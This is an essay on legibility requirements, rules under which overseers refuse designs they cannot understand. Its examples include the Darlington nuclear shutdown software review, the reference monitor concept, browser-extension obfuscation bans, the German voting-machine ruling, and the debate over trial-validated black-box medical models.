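# Legibility requirements that refuse what overseers cannot understand

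## What it means to refuse whatever an overseer cannot understand

A legibility requirement is a rule that permits only what an overseer can inspect and understand. In the late 1980s, Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, applied such a rule to the Darlington power station, east of Toronto, which was otherwise ready to run. Darlington was the first plant in the country to leave the emergency shutdown of its reactors to software. Engineers had finished the programs and tested them extensively, but the board withheld the operating licence because it could not tell from the code and its documentation whether the programs were fit for the job.

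Each of Darlington's four reactors has two separate shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid poison. About 20,000 lines of FORTRAN and Pascal determined when to trigger them. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reports that the board had raised no objection in principle to computers in this role in 1982. Five years later, the board had enough doubts to hire the software researcher David Parnas, who concluded that the documentation "did not make review possible". Parnas wanted the software redesigned. Ontario Hydro, the utility, refused, replying that the code had a good history and that nobody had found a safety problem in it.

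*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the method the two sides agreed on in 1989 to make the existing code readable. The developers wrote out the required behaviour of each shutdown system as mathematical tables. A team of analysts turned every subprogram into tables relating its inputs to its outputs. A separate team compared the two sets and investigated each difference, and the developers then walked the board through the results. Craigen and colleagues put the effort at 35 person-years. The board licensed the plant for full power in February 1990.

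### The rule and its neighbours

Here the *overseer* is whoever decides whether to permit something, and the *proposer* is whoever asks for permission, such as a firm, an engineer or an AI system. A legibility requirement normally sits on top of *default-deny*, under which the overseer forbids whatever they have not positively approved. Nuclear law works this way. *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, a paper by Asmis, the former head of the division that dealt with such software at the Canadian regulator, explains that nobody may run a nuclear station, or the software inside it, without going through an approval process. Default-deny settles what happens while the overseer is undecided, but not what the proposer must show to get approval. An overseer could approve a device that nobody understands because it did well in trials.

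That would be an *outcome test*, a rule that judges a design by how it performs in trials or use, regardless of how it works inside. Ontario Hydro argued for its code on this basis. The board resisted because software does not behave continuously. When engineers load a containment building to 1.15 times its design pressure and it holds, Asmis points out, they can infer that it will hold at every lower pressure. But a program may respond correctly at two neighbouring test points and wrongly at a point between them, so he calls software testing "purely anecdotal". This objection applies only where good behaviour in the cases tried is poor evidence about the cases not tried.

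Liability applies later, after harm has occurred. A legislature can let designers build what they like, whether or not anyone understands it, and make them pay for the damage. The threat of having to pay restrains a designer only if someone can trace the harm back to the design and the designer is still around and able to pay. Those are strong assumptions to make about a reactor accident.

Legibility is easy to confuse with disclosure, which obliges the proposer only to hand over what they have. Bill Kelly, who worked on the verification at Darlington, recalls in *Parnas Tables* that many of the design documents had never been written and that those that did exist were unsuited to a formal review. Ontario Hydro could have published every page without helping the board understand the design. Under a legibility requirement, the proposer must produce whatever the overseer needs to understand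 the proposal, and gets no permission until then.

Browser makers apply a similar rule at far lower stakes and to far more proposers. Google's *Code Readability Requirements* forbid developers of Chrome extensions to obfuscate their code or conceal what it does. The ban began in October 2018, when the store held more than 180,000 extensions, according to VentureBeat's *Google updates Chrome Web Store review process*. Google still allows minification, which removes spaces and comments and shortens long names to make files smaller. Minified code is harder to read, but, as The Register (2018) observed, developers do not generally minify to disguise anything. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also defines obfuscation partly by its purpose. Its *Source code submission* applies the term to code that someone has transformed with the intention of making it hard for a human to follow. Both companies therefore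 ban concealment, which is a little weaker than a full legibility requirement because it does not cover code that is baffling only because the problem is hard or the programmer was careless.

### Why the overseer can be the less clever party

Asmis reminds an audience of professional software inspectors that "regulators are not software engineers". His board was still able to restrain people who knew much more about the programs than it did, because refusing a program takes less knowledge than judging it.

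To declare an unfamiliar program safe, an overseer must establish what it will do under every condition that matters, which may take more skill than writing it did. An overseer can find out that they do not understand the program just by checking whether they can predict its output for a given input, say what each part is for, and explain why a particular failure cannot happen. A novice can fail all of these tests and know it. The proposer must then explain the program, and a more capable proposer is better able to do so. At Darlington, the people who built the software had to put it into tables. When they later rewrote it, they wrote the requirements in a form that nuclear engineers could read and check, even if the engineers could not have written them that way themselves.

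A club player who takes advice from a grandmaster is in the same position. He cannot tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder, or either from a malicious suggestion, but he can play only the moves whose point he sees. He will miss some wins this way, but he will never fall into a trap by playing a move that baffled him. This protection holds however much stronger the grandmaster is or becomes, as long as the club player sticks to the policy and is honest with himself about what he sees.

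A legibility requirement can still let a harmful design through, because a clever proposer may make the design look simple, and an overseer who feels that they understand it will approve it. Researchers have run experiments on how often inspectors catch planted or accidental faults in designs they can read.

Competent people can disagree about whether something is understandable. Ontario Hydro hired its own reviewer, Nancy Leveson, an academic who was as concerned as Parnas about software in critical systems. She looked at the same code and thought it was reviewable with some changes she suggested. An overseer has to decide how much understanding is enough, and one who sets a high standard can refuse nearly anything.

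### What has to be understood, and by whom

A legibility requirement may apply to a design, a single action, or the reasons for a decision, and an overseer can understand one of these without understanding the others. Darlington's trip computers send a signal that either shuts the reactor down or does not. That action was easy to understand, but the reviewers could not understand the design that produced it. If the board had asked only for reasons, it might have accepted a log showing which reading had crossed which limit, which would not have shown how the program behaved on readings it had not yet received. Legislators make this narrower demand when they impose an *explanation duty*, a legal duty to state the reasons for a decision. The duty restricts the choice of design indirectly, by ruling out methods that cannot supply reasons.

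A legibility requirement also depends on whose understanding counts. The standard may be an ordinary citizen's understanding, as Germany's constitutional court required for voting machines in 2009, or an expert's, as at Darlington. The overseer can also demand a formal proof and run a program that verifies each step. The overseer then has to understand what the proof establishes and trust the program, but need not follow the proof itself. Wassyng and colleagues caution that a proof from an unverified theorem prover needs other evidence to support it.

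The proposer's own understanding does not count. Joel Reymont, a developer, offered the maintainers of the programming language OCaml a change of more than 13,000 lines, mostly written by Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code under his supervision. He reported in the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)* that all the tests passed and that he could "follow, understand and reason about" the implementation. The maintainer Gabriel Scherer turned it down. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, a brief second-hand account, lists among his reasons the difficulty of reviewing so large a change with few reviewers, doubts about copyright, the lack of any earlier discussion of the design, and the burden of upkeep. The refusal was therefore only partly about legibility, but it shows that code need not be cryptic to be illegible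 in practice, since the maintainers did not have time to read 13,000 lines.

### Two errors and a price

An overseer can make two kinds of mistake. A *false refusal* occurs when the overseer rejects a safe and useful option because they could not understand it. A *false admission* occurs when the overseer accepts a harmful option because it looked understandable and safe.

Mozilla made something close to a false refusal in September 2024, when its reviewers flagged every version of uBlock Origin Lite, a content blocker for Firefox. According to Neowin's *uBlock Origin Lite maker ends Firefox store support*, they flagged it because it apparently collected user data and contained "minified, concatenated or otherwise machine-generated code". The developer, Raymond Hill, replied that anyone with a basic knowledge of JavaScript could see within seconds that this was wrong. Mozilla conceded that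 its decision had been incorrect and restored the extension, but Hill removed it from the store anyway, as gHacks' *Mozilla's massive lapse in judgement causes clash with uBlock Origin developer* (2024) reported. Better reviewers would have prevented this mistake but could not prevent all false refusals, because even an overseer who applies the rule perfectly will refuse every safe design they cannot understand.

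The *legibility cost* is the performance, money or time lost by using the best understandable option instead of the best option. At Darlington it was mostly time. Using the lower of two estimates of what the station cost to build, Kelly calculates that interest on the debt came to about $1.8 million a day. He puts the cost of the verification at more than $18 million. The board then required the utility to rewrite the software anyway, so that later changes would be easier to check. Kelly concludes that about $30 million bought "no increase in safety". Parnas disagrees, saying the review exposed a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Kelly was on the side that paid for the work and Parnas was on the side that had demanded it, and their disagreement shows how hard it is to judge afterwards what a refusal was worth.

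### An illustrative sum

A small calculation shows what the choice turns on. Its numbers are invented.

Take all the options that an overseer cannot understand. A share *q* of them is harmful, and each harmful one causes a loss *L*. Each of the others brings a gain *g* over the best legible option. An overseer who refuses them all falls back on the best legible option and so gains and loses nothing. An overseer who admits them all expects (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* per option. Refusing all therefore beats admitting all when

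*qL* > (1 − *q*)*g*,

and the two policies break even at *q* = *g* / (*g* + *L*).

Suppose the gain from an improvement, *g*, is 2 and the loss from a harmful option, *L*, is 500. The break-even share of harmful options is then 2/502, or about 0.4%. If more than one illegible option in 251 is harmful, the overseer does better to refuse them all. When the possible loss is hundreds of times the possible gain, refusing every illegible option can be the right rule even if nearly all of them would have been improvements.

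Suppose the overseer has another test, which catches 90% of the harmful options and raises no false alarms. Only a tenth of the harm gets through, so the condition becomes 0.1*qL* > (1 − *q*)*g*, and the break-even share rises to 2/52, or about 3.8%. This can reverse the decision. If 10 of every 1,000 illegible options are harmful, admitting all 1,000 without the test gains 1,980 and loses 5,000. With the test, only one harmful option gets through, so the loss falls to 500 and the net gain is 1,480. A good outcome test is thus the strongest rival to a legibility requirement, and much of the dispute between their supporters is about whether a test can catch 90% of harmful options and whether anyone can know that it does.

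| Other test available | Break-even share of harmful options |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.4% |
| Catches 90%, no false alarms | about 3.8% |
| Catches 90%, but also rejects half of the safe options | about 2.0% |
| Catches 99%, no false alarms | about 29% |

The sum allows only two policies, but real overseers often have others. They can refuse for now and leave the proposer to do the work of making the design legible, as the board did at Darlington. They can also apply the rule only where *L* is large. Asmis writes that the system that controls Darlington's reactors in normal operation never went through such an inspection, because the method was too laborious for anything less critical than the shutdown systems. Some overseers weigh the effort of review case by case. A draft policy for the compiler project LLVM, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, borrows from the writer Nadia Eghbal the idea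 of a contribution "too complex or unwieldy to review, given the potential upside", which leaves room for a contribution whose benefits justify the effort of reviewing it.

The arithmetic also misleads in some cases, most seriously when a loss is irreversible. Expected values are a sensible guide when an overseer faces many similar choices and can make up a loss on one with gains on the others. If *q* is 0.3%, just under the break-even share, the expected value favours admission every time, but after 500 admissions the chance that at least one was harmful is about 78%. The gains would cover a bad quarter. If the harm is one from which nobody recovers, though, the overseer has probably lost everything by then, with no later gains to offset it, even though each admission was a favourable bet.

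An overseer may also not know *q*. Asmis recalls that when the Canadian board had to decide about Darlington, it already had a list of accident scenarios and their consequences (*L*), but did not know how the software might fail or how likely it was to do so (*q*). Overseers are usually in this position, because the options they cannot understand are the ones whose dangers are hardest to estimate. A record of past admissions helps only slowly. To be 95% confident that *q* is below 0.4%, an overseer would need to see about 750 illegible options in a row do no harm.

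Figures that seem to supply *q* may measure something else. ITPro's *Google to lock down Chrome extensions* reported that when Google banned obfuscated code, it announced that over 70% of the malicious and policy-violating extensions it blocked contained such code. This is the share of bad extensions that were unreadable, whereas *q* is the share of unreadable extensions that were bad, which depends on how many honest developers obfuscate. Suppose that one submission in a hundred is malicious and that 70% of malicious submissions are obfuscated. If a tenth of honest developers obfuscate their code, about 6.6% of the obfuscated extensions are malicious, but if half of them do, the share is about 1.4%.

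Finally, the calculation treats *q* as fixed, but some proposers deliberately hide harm in designs that nobody can inspect. Once an overseer starts admitting illegible designs, those proposers have a reason to submit more of them, so *q* rises in response to the policy that assumed it was low. A ban discourages these submissions, but a determined proposer may switch to harmful designs that look simple, which the ban does not stop. The backup test's 90% catch rate was also probably measured on accidental faults. The test may catch a far lower share of faults designed to pass it, in which case the break-even share falls from 3.8% back towards 0.4%.

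## The case for refusing designs that cannot be inspected

A test that catches accidental faults may miss faults that someone designed to evade it. The US Air Force had this problem in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share computers, because a separate machine for each level of secrecy was expensive. But anyone who can write and run programs on a shared machine can try to write one that takes it over and reads everybody's files. The Air Force put the problem to a panel of specialists, and Anderson (1972) reported their answer in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The panel thought a solution might cut the cost of running the computers that held classified data by 20 to 40%.

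One way to test a computer's security is to have a "tiger team" of clever people try to break in. These teams had beaten every system they were known to have attacked, but Anderson still thought them a poor test. A team's findings depend on who is in it. Owners who repair every flaw a team reports cannot be sure that there were no others. If a team fails to get in, the owners still do not know whether the system is secure, because another team might succeed.

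A tester sees only what a program does in the cases tried, but an inspector who has read the whole program can sometimes determine what it will do in every case. Suppose that only one line of a program opens files, and that the program cannot reach that line without first checking the user's permission. The inspector then knows, without running the program, that no input will make it open a file without that check.

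Inspection has its biggest advantage over testing when the fault is deliberate. Anderson worried about trap doors, code hidden in an operating system so that a private signal will suspend its security checks. If the signal is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a million numbers a second needs about 585,000 years to try them all. Someone reading the code sees a comparison with a constant that nobody can explain, and under a legibility requirement that is enough to refuse the program, even if the reader can't guess the constant's purpose. This example somewhat overstates the advantage of inspection, since a saboteur who expects readers can make a trap door look like an ordinary mistake. But he still has to fool someone who is looking directly at the trap door, which a tester would almost certainly never trigger.

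### A gatekeeper small enough to check

The Air Force panel wanted designers to put everything that security depended on into one small part of the operating system, and inspectors to concentrate on that part rather than the whole system.

The part works from a table. Each row stands for a user or a program, and each column for something they might want to use, such as a file or a printer. The cell where they meet lists what is allowed, perhaps reading but not writing. Whenever a program tries to use anything, the mechanism looks up the cell and blocks the attempt unless the cell permits it. Anderson called the idea a *reference monitor* and set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

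- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the mechanism can give himself any permission he likes.
- The system must invoke it every time. If the designers let some programs go round it, security depends on those programs too, and they must meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, and for them to be sure that the analysis and tests are complete.

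Anderson limits the size of this mechanism because it *is* the security of the system, so it has to work in all cases. If it is too big for anyone to establish that it does, nobody has a basis for certifying the system.

The limit on size is a legibility requirement, and the other two requirements make it practical. If no program can alter or bypass the mechanism, inspectors can leave all the other programs unread, however large or badly written they are, so only a small fraction of the code has to be understandable.

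Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which was a kind of checking mechanism. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. If the operating system itself is counted as the mechanism, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since several teams had already broken in.

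The inspection at Darlington gives an idea of how many instructions are too many to inspect. At its pace of roughly 570 lines per person-year, inspecting GCOS III would have taken between 350 and 525 person-years, counting each instruction as a line. This estimate may be too high, because an instruction is usually less work to inspect than a line of FORTRAN. It could also be too low, because it ignores the interactions between parts, which grow in number faster than the parts do.

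Anderson thought that reading the code was not enough, because a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can insert a trap door that does not appear in the source code. He therefore wanted the developers either to certify the compiler or to check its output independently, and people with security clearances to write the security code under controlled conditions. So even this early and demanding case for inspection relied partly on trusting the people who did the work.

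### Which way the mistakes fall

In 1975 two computer scientists at MIT, Saltzer and Schroeder, gave the same ideas a more general form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which offered eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Teachers still use them, and Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduced the page that lists them for his students at the University of California, San Diego. Two of the eight, *economy of mechanism* and *fail-safe defaults*, supply much of the reasoning behind legibility requirements.

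Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. This is common advice for any design, but Saltzer and Schroeder had a particular reason for applying it to computer security. Suppose that a programmer's mistake lets any user open the payroll file by typing its name backwards. Nobody does this in ordinary work, so years of trouble-free use will not reveal the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that finding such errors requires reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, which succeeds only if the design is small and simple.

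The argument is weak where it moves from ordinary use to testing, because a tester can try odd inputs on purpose and may well type the name backwards. It is much stronger for errors that a tester is unlikely to trigger even when trying, such as the 64-bit trap door.

The principle of fail-safe defaults applies default-deny to computer access. Saltzer and Schroeder credited it to E. L. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired the Air Force panel. They gave two reasons for it. First, the designers of a large system will not think carefully about every object, and whatever they overlook gets the default treatment. Second, people notice mistakes sooner when the default is refusal. If the designers of a system with 10,000 files overlook 100 of them and the default is refusal, nobody can open those files, and their owners complain within days. If the default were access, anyone could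 open them, and the people who found out might prefer to keep quiet.

An overseer who wrongly refuses a design is more likely to hear about it than one who wrongly approves a design. Mozilla learned of its mistake over uBlock Origin Lite because the developer complained. If the reviewers had approved a harmful extension that looked harmless, its developer would not have told them. Someone who favours refusing what overseers do not understand can therefore regard false refusals as the less serious mistake.

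The complaints an overseer receives are a poor guide to how much is lost when it refuses unfamiliar designs. Designers report the refusals they receive, but a designer who expects a refusal may never develop an unfamiliar design, so the overseer hears no complaint about it.

Both principles soon shaped real projects. Schroeder took part in a three-year effort to produce a simpler version of the core of Multics, a time-sharing operating system, so that a security audit might become feasible. The *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* summarises that work. Other developers built small kernels from scratch, including one for Digital Equipment's VAX computers that the company cancelled before selling it.

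### Testing every case

Nuclear regulators in the United States have made simplicity part of a bargain with control system designers about a weakness of backup equipment.

A power station guards against a broken component by installing several copies. If four copies each fail at random once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, all four fail together only once in a trillion demands. This calculation doesn't hold for software, because four copies of one program contain the same defects. A reading that makes one copy fail makes them all fail, so the chance of losing all four is about the same as the chance of losing one. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. They usually protect against it with diversity, which means backing up the system with another that works differently.

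The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require an applicant to add further protection against such a failure if the device has been tested exhaustively. According to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review these applications, the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the program's logic, and every transition between its modes of operation. If a sensor gives a continuous reading, the tests must cover its whole range and go past both ends. The applicant must also have run the tests on a device that accurately represents the one going into the plant, and checked every output against a result specified in advance.

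The number of tests needed to meet this demand grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A device with *n* on/off inputs has 2ⁿ combinations of inputs. If it remembers earlier inputs, its response may also depend on their order, and there are 2ⁿᵏ sequences of *k* combinations. The table gives the time needed at 1,000 tests a second.

| On/off inputs | Every combination once | Every sequence of two combinations |
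|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 17 minutes | 35 years |
| 30 | 12 days | 37 million years |
| 40 | 35 years | 38 trillion years |

Faster equipment barely helps, because a thousandfold increase in speed allows only ten more on/off inputs to be tested in the same time. A single sensor that reports 4,096 different values counts as 12 on/off inputs, so four of them count as 48, and testing each combination once takes about 8,900 years. The SCSC Newsletter (2019), which serves engineers of safety-critical systems, calculated a similar figure of 5,000 years for a system that it described as simple and that had the same number of input states.

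A designer who wants the exemption has to simplify. Removing one input halves the testing. Removing the device's memory moves the device from the right-hand column of the table to the middle one. Splitting a 40-input device with no memory into two 20-input devices cuts the testing time from 35 years to 35 minutes, provided the two really are separate. The NRC's staff expect only a few systems with relatively simple designs to be fully testable.

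Strictly speaking, this criterion is an outcome test, since it doesn't require anyone to read the program. It avoids the usual objection to outcome tests because it covers every sequence rather than a sample. But it depends on inspection more than it seems to, because testers can't claim to have tried every sequence until they know what the device remembers. If a hidden counter changed the output after the ten-thousandth reading, any set of tests that stopped sooner would miss it, so testers have to look inside the device to rule one out.

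The NRC does not automatically refuse a device that is too complicated for the criterion, but the applicant must deal with the common failure in some other way. In effect, an illegible design carries an extra requirement, which until recently was usually a second, different system.

In August 2022 Daniel Dorman, the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to relax the requirement for diverse backups. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) proposed keeping the existing route but also letting applicants argue from risk, even for having no diverse automatic backup at all. The commissioners approved the plan with edits in May 2023. An applicant must now provide a diverse backup only if a common-cause failure would matter to the overall risk and the applicant has not shown that another design technique deals with it adequately.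 The control room must still have independent displays and manual controls for the most critical functions, unless the applicant offers something equally safe.

Someone who favours inspection has a good reason to dislike this change. Reviewers can check whether a test covered every case, but an argument from risk may need an estimate of how likely a failure is, and the NRC concedes in its own guidance that traditional design analysis cannot predict that. A wrong estimate does little damage if the consequences of failure are small. If they are large, the applicant again has to guess what share of illegible designs would do harm.

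### Reading a shutdown program as tables

Kelly notes that Canada's regulator insisted on reviewing the code for Darlington's two shutdown systems even though the engineers had designed them differently to make shared errors less likely. According to Asmis, a regulator wants evidence that the software meets its requirements and does nothing unsafe. A second, different program may protect the plant when the first one fails, but it provides no evidence about what either program does.

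The tables that Parnas championed supplied that evidence. A small invented example shows how. Suppose that a trip computer must shut the reactor down at high pressure, and must not flicker on and off when the pressure hovers near the limit. The requirement is:

| Pressure reading | Signal |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | Trip |
| More than 95 but less than 100 | Same as before |
| 95 or less | No trip |

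A nuclear engineer who has never written a program can check two things here: that the rows cover every possible reading, and that no reading falls into two rows, which could give contradictory orders. The analysts then write a second table by working out from the code what the program actually does. If the programmer wrote "more than 100" where the requirement was "100 or more", anyone comparing the tables can see that the top rows differ. A test using a random reading from a sensor with 4,096 values would have one chance in 4,096 of exposing the mistake. A good tester would try exactly 100 on purpose, but a real shutdown program has many conditions that depend on one another, and comparing complete tables covers every combination of borderline values, which is more than testers can try.

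After licensing the station, the board gave the utility some years to complete the rewrite, as Wassyng and colleagues report. This time the engineers wrote the tables during development. Lawford and Wassyng describe how they checked the design against a model by Parnas and his colleague Jan Madey that keeps four kinds of quantity apart: what the sensors measure (*m*), the numbers the software reads, the numbers it writes, and what then happens in the plant. The requirement, REQ, relates the last of these to *m*. The software, SOF, connects only the two in the middle, while the sensors (IN) and the machinery (OUT) supply the ends. In simplified form, the reviewers need to know that

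REQ(*m*) = OUT(SOF(IN(*m*)))

for every *m* that can occur. Putting it this way stops a reviewer from approving software that handles its numbers perfectly but misinterprets what the sensors are reporting. Special tools turned the tables into theorems, and a theorem-proving program verified most of the functional requirements. A further comparison of tables covered the code against the design.

Most of the cost of the original inspection came from the delay. By Kelly's figures, the verification cost about as much as ten days' interest on the station's debt, so each month the reactor stood idle cost the utility roughly three times as much as the verification. This is a strong argument against asking for legibility after a plant is finished, but a much weaker one against asking for it at the start, when the station is still under construction and the programmers can write code that others can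 read.

### When the overseer is a citizen

Engineers defend inspection as a way to prevent accidents. Germany's constitutional court defended it on grounds that would apply even to a machine that never went wrong.

About two million Germans voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap in the 2005 federal election. The machines stored votes only electronically and printed totals at the end of the day. The national metrology institute had examined sample machines, but the interior ministry would not publish the institute's reports or Nedap's documents, citing the company's trade secrets. After two complainants challenged the machines, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that they had violated the constitution.

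The judges began with the public nature of elections, which they derived from the constitutional principles of democracy, the republic and the rule of law. They reasoned that voters hand over the power of the state at an election, so their trust in the result must be well founded. This requires that each citizen be able to check the essential steps reliably without special technical knowledge, which the Nedap machines did not allow. Voters could see on the display that the machine had registered a vote, and officials could compare the number of votes with the number of voters, but neither could tell whether the machine had recorded the votes correctly. Reading the memory again would only repeat any error in it. The judges added that fraud with paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas one altered program can affect every machine that runs it.

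The government pointed to its safeguards, such as official approval of each type of machine and secure storage. The judges replied that these could not replace the citizen's own check, and neither could publishing the source code, which only specialists can evaluate. They asked for more than Saltzer and Schroeder had, because they did not think it enough for experts alone to be able to check a design. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is that a design should be open, so that many reviewers can examine it and a sceptical user can convince himself that it is adequate.

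Other constitutional interests can justify exceptions, such as postal voting, which lets more people take part. The judges found no such interest here. Machines prevent some spoiled ballots and counting errors, but they could do that and still leave a record that people can check. The constitution does not require a quick result, and paper ballots usually produced one within hours.

The judges struck down the ordinance that governed voting machines and ruled that using the Nedap models was unconstitutional. They did not order new elections, because nobody had shown any sign of malfunction or manipulation and they thought it more important to preserve a parliament elected in good faith. They also accepted that other machines could be acceptable, such as one that prints each vote on paper for the voter to check and keeps the paper for a recount.

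This last point limits how far the judgment supports inspecting designs. The judges required that people understand the steps of the election, but not the machine's circuits. A machine with a paper record can be impossible to understand inside, because citizens can count the paper themselves.

Their argument is stronger than the engineers' in another respect, because it does not depend on whether the harm from illegible options outweighs the gains. Even if all the machines were known to be free of faults, so that refusing them would prevent no losses, citizens would still have to take the election result on trust. But the argument depends on what an election is for, so it does not apply to a device that people merely want to work.

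On 12 June 2018, the French Constitutional Council set a related limit when it reviewed a new data-protection law that let public authorities base individual decisions entirely on algorithms. It upheld the law but ruled that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules, unless the official body responsible for the algorithm controls and validates the changes. That body must understand the algorithm and how it develops well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case. This requires less public understanding than the German judgment does, because citizens need only be able to follow the authority's account of the algorithm, not check it themselves. But the authority cannot give an honest account of rules that have changed without its knowledge, so the duty to explain rules out some designs.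 The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin similarly argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models rather than on black boxes explained afterwards.

### A simple part in a complicated whole

Opponents of the rule can grant that inspectors understand a small part perfectly and still deny that this makes anyone safe, because accidents and break-ins often come from the way parts interact. The NRC's guidance gives them some support, warning that connecting functions that used to run on separate equipment can create new kinds of failure, and that shared equipment makes the consequences harder to trace. Even a flawless reference monitor would not stop someone who had stolen a colleague's password. Anderson stated that his monitor assumed the system identifies its users correctly, guards protect the building, nobody can tamper with the communication lines, and the hardware works.

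Advocates reply that they promised only that one important property would hold whatever the rest of the system did, not that the whole system would be safe. If no program can alter or bypass the monitor, a badly written program elsewhere cannot give a user access to a file that the table denies him. For the same reason, Canada's regulator did not have to inspect the software that ran Darlington's reactors from day to day, because a separate shutdown system could stop the reactors. On interactions, advocates can point to American rules that limit the connections between protection and control systems. Where connections exist, the NRC's reviewers assess the linked equipment by the methods appropriate to its most safety-significant part, so a designer who wants to keep a complicated system out of the strictest review has to keep it separate.

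This is a good reply when the harm must pass through the part the inspectors have checked and that part can stop it safely.

Access control does not always meet the condition about where the harm passes. Suppose a user runs a borrowed program on a confidential file he is entitled to read. The program reads the file with his permission and copies the contents to a place where the program's author can collect them. The monitor checks each step against the table and allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term *confinement* for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. A correct monitor is not enough for confinement, because the harm comes from combining steps that the table allows individually.

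Nuclear protection systems can fail the condition about stopping safely. Dropping the control rods into a reactor is nearly always cautious, but this is not true of every protective action. The NRC's staff describe an emergency cooling system that starts only partially while the control room display shows that it has started fully. Operators may take longer to recognise and correct this than if the system had not started at all. Inspectors could hope to fully check the small program that starts the cooling system, but to rule out this failure they also have to understand the cooling system itself, the display and how operators will interpret it.

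## The case for judging results instead of inner workings

An overseer could have the operators start the emergency cooling system while engineers measure the flow of water, instead of studying the program, the display and the operators' habits. People want a cooling system to cool the reactor, and on this view understanding the system is only one way to find out whether it will. If a trial can answer that question, an overseer who also demands understanding will reject safe designs with no benefit. Performance-based building codes and proposals to hold AI developers to outcome-based commitments both rest on this reasoning.

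A trial can also be better evidence than an inspection. An inspector predicts what a design will do from a theory of how its parts behave, and the prediction is only as good as the theory. A trial includes whatever the theory left out. If the control room display misleads operators when the cooling system starts only partially, a realistic rehearsal of that failure could reveal the problem even if no inspector thought to look for it.

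Medicine is the best example of judging results instead of inner workings, because drug regulators have relied on trials for decades, often without a good theory of how a drug works.

### Medicines that nobody can explain

Drug approval in the United States is default-deny, meaning that a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to supply evidence that the drug is safe and effective, but it does not have to explain how the drug works. It normally tests the drug on a small number of volunteers to find a tolerable dose, then on a larger group of patients to look for signs of benefit, and finally on hundreds or thousands of patients randomly assigned to the drug or a comparison treatment.

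Random assignment lets researchers find out whether a drug works without knowing what it does inside the body. Suppose they toss a coin for each of 2,000 patients, so that about 1,000 get the drug and 1,000 do not. The two groups will have much the same mix of ages, diets, genes and everything else that affects survival, including causes nobody has discovered. If 100 patients die in the untreated group and 60 in the treated group, the researchers can be fairly sure that the drug caused the difference, because a useless drug would produce a gap that large in only about one trial in a thousand.

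American drug labels have a section on the drug's mechanism of action, where the manufacturer must state if the mechanism is unknown. Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2012 that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body on which a drug chiefly acts), and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. A strict legibility requirement would have kept those drugs from patients.

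In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended *black-box models* in medicine, which are predictive models whose workings people cannot follow, by pointing to treatments that doctors used without understanding them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London borrows an example from Aristotle, in which a person who knows from experience that chicken keeps people healthy may do patients more good than a theorist who knows only that lean meat does. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter, but doctors rarely know that much about a disease, so their explanation of a treatment often deserves less trust than a trial of it.

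London's best evidence is a list of treatments that made sense but did not work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group. An overseer who asked only for an intelligible rationale would have wrongly approved both treatments. London also notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach the last phase of testing fail there, although their developers generally had a theory of why they should work.

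Refusing a black-box model still leaves patients with decisions that no one can inspect. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an unusual patient draws on associations built up over years of practice, and may be unable to say what they are. In the earlier *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London argues that statistical methods often outperform clinicians at diagnosis and prediction, and that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at both. He wants regulators to approve a model for the specific task on which trials have validated it, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients die when diagnoses are less accurate.

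London himself discusses the hardest case for his view. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the most accurate, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care for extra treatment. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home might have killed some of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on.

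His reply is correct, but it makes the outcome test harder and riskier than it first appears. Checking the network against more hospital records would have made it look good, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care. The hospital could have exposed the danger only by running a trial in which doctors acted on the predictions, at some risk to the patients in it. London does ask for such trials. Someone reading the simpler model could spot the problem without putting any patient at risk.

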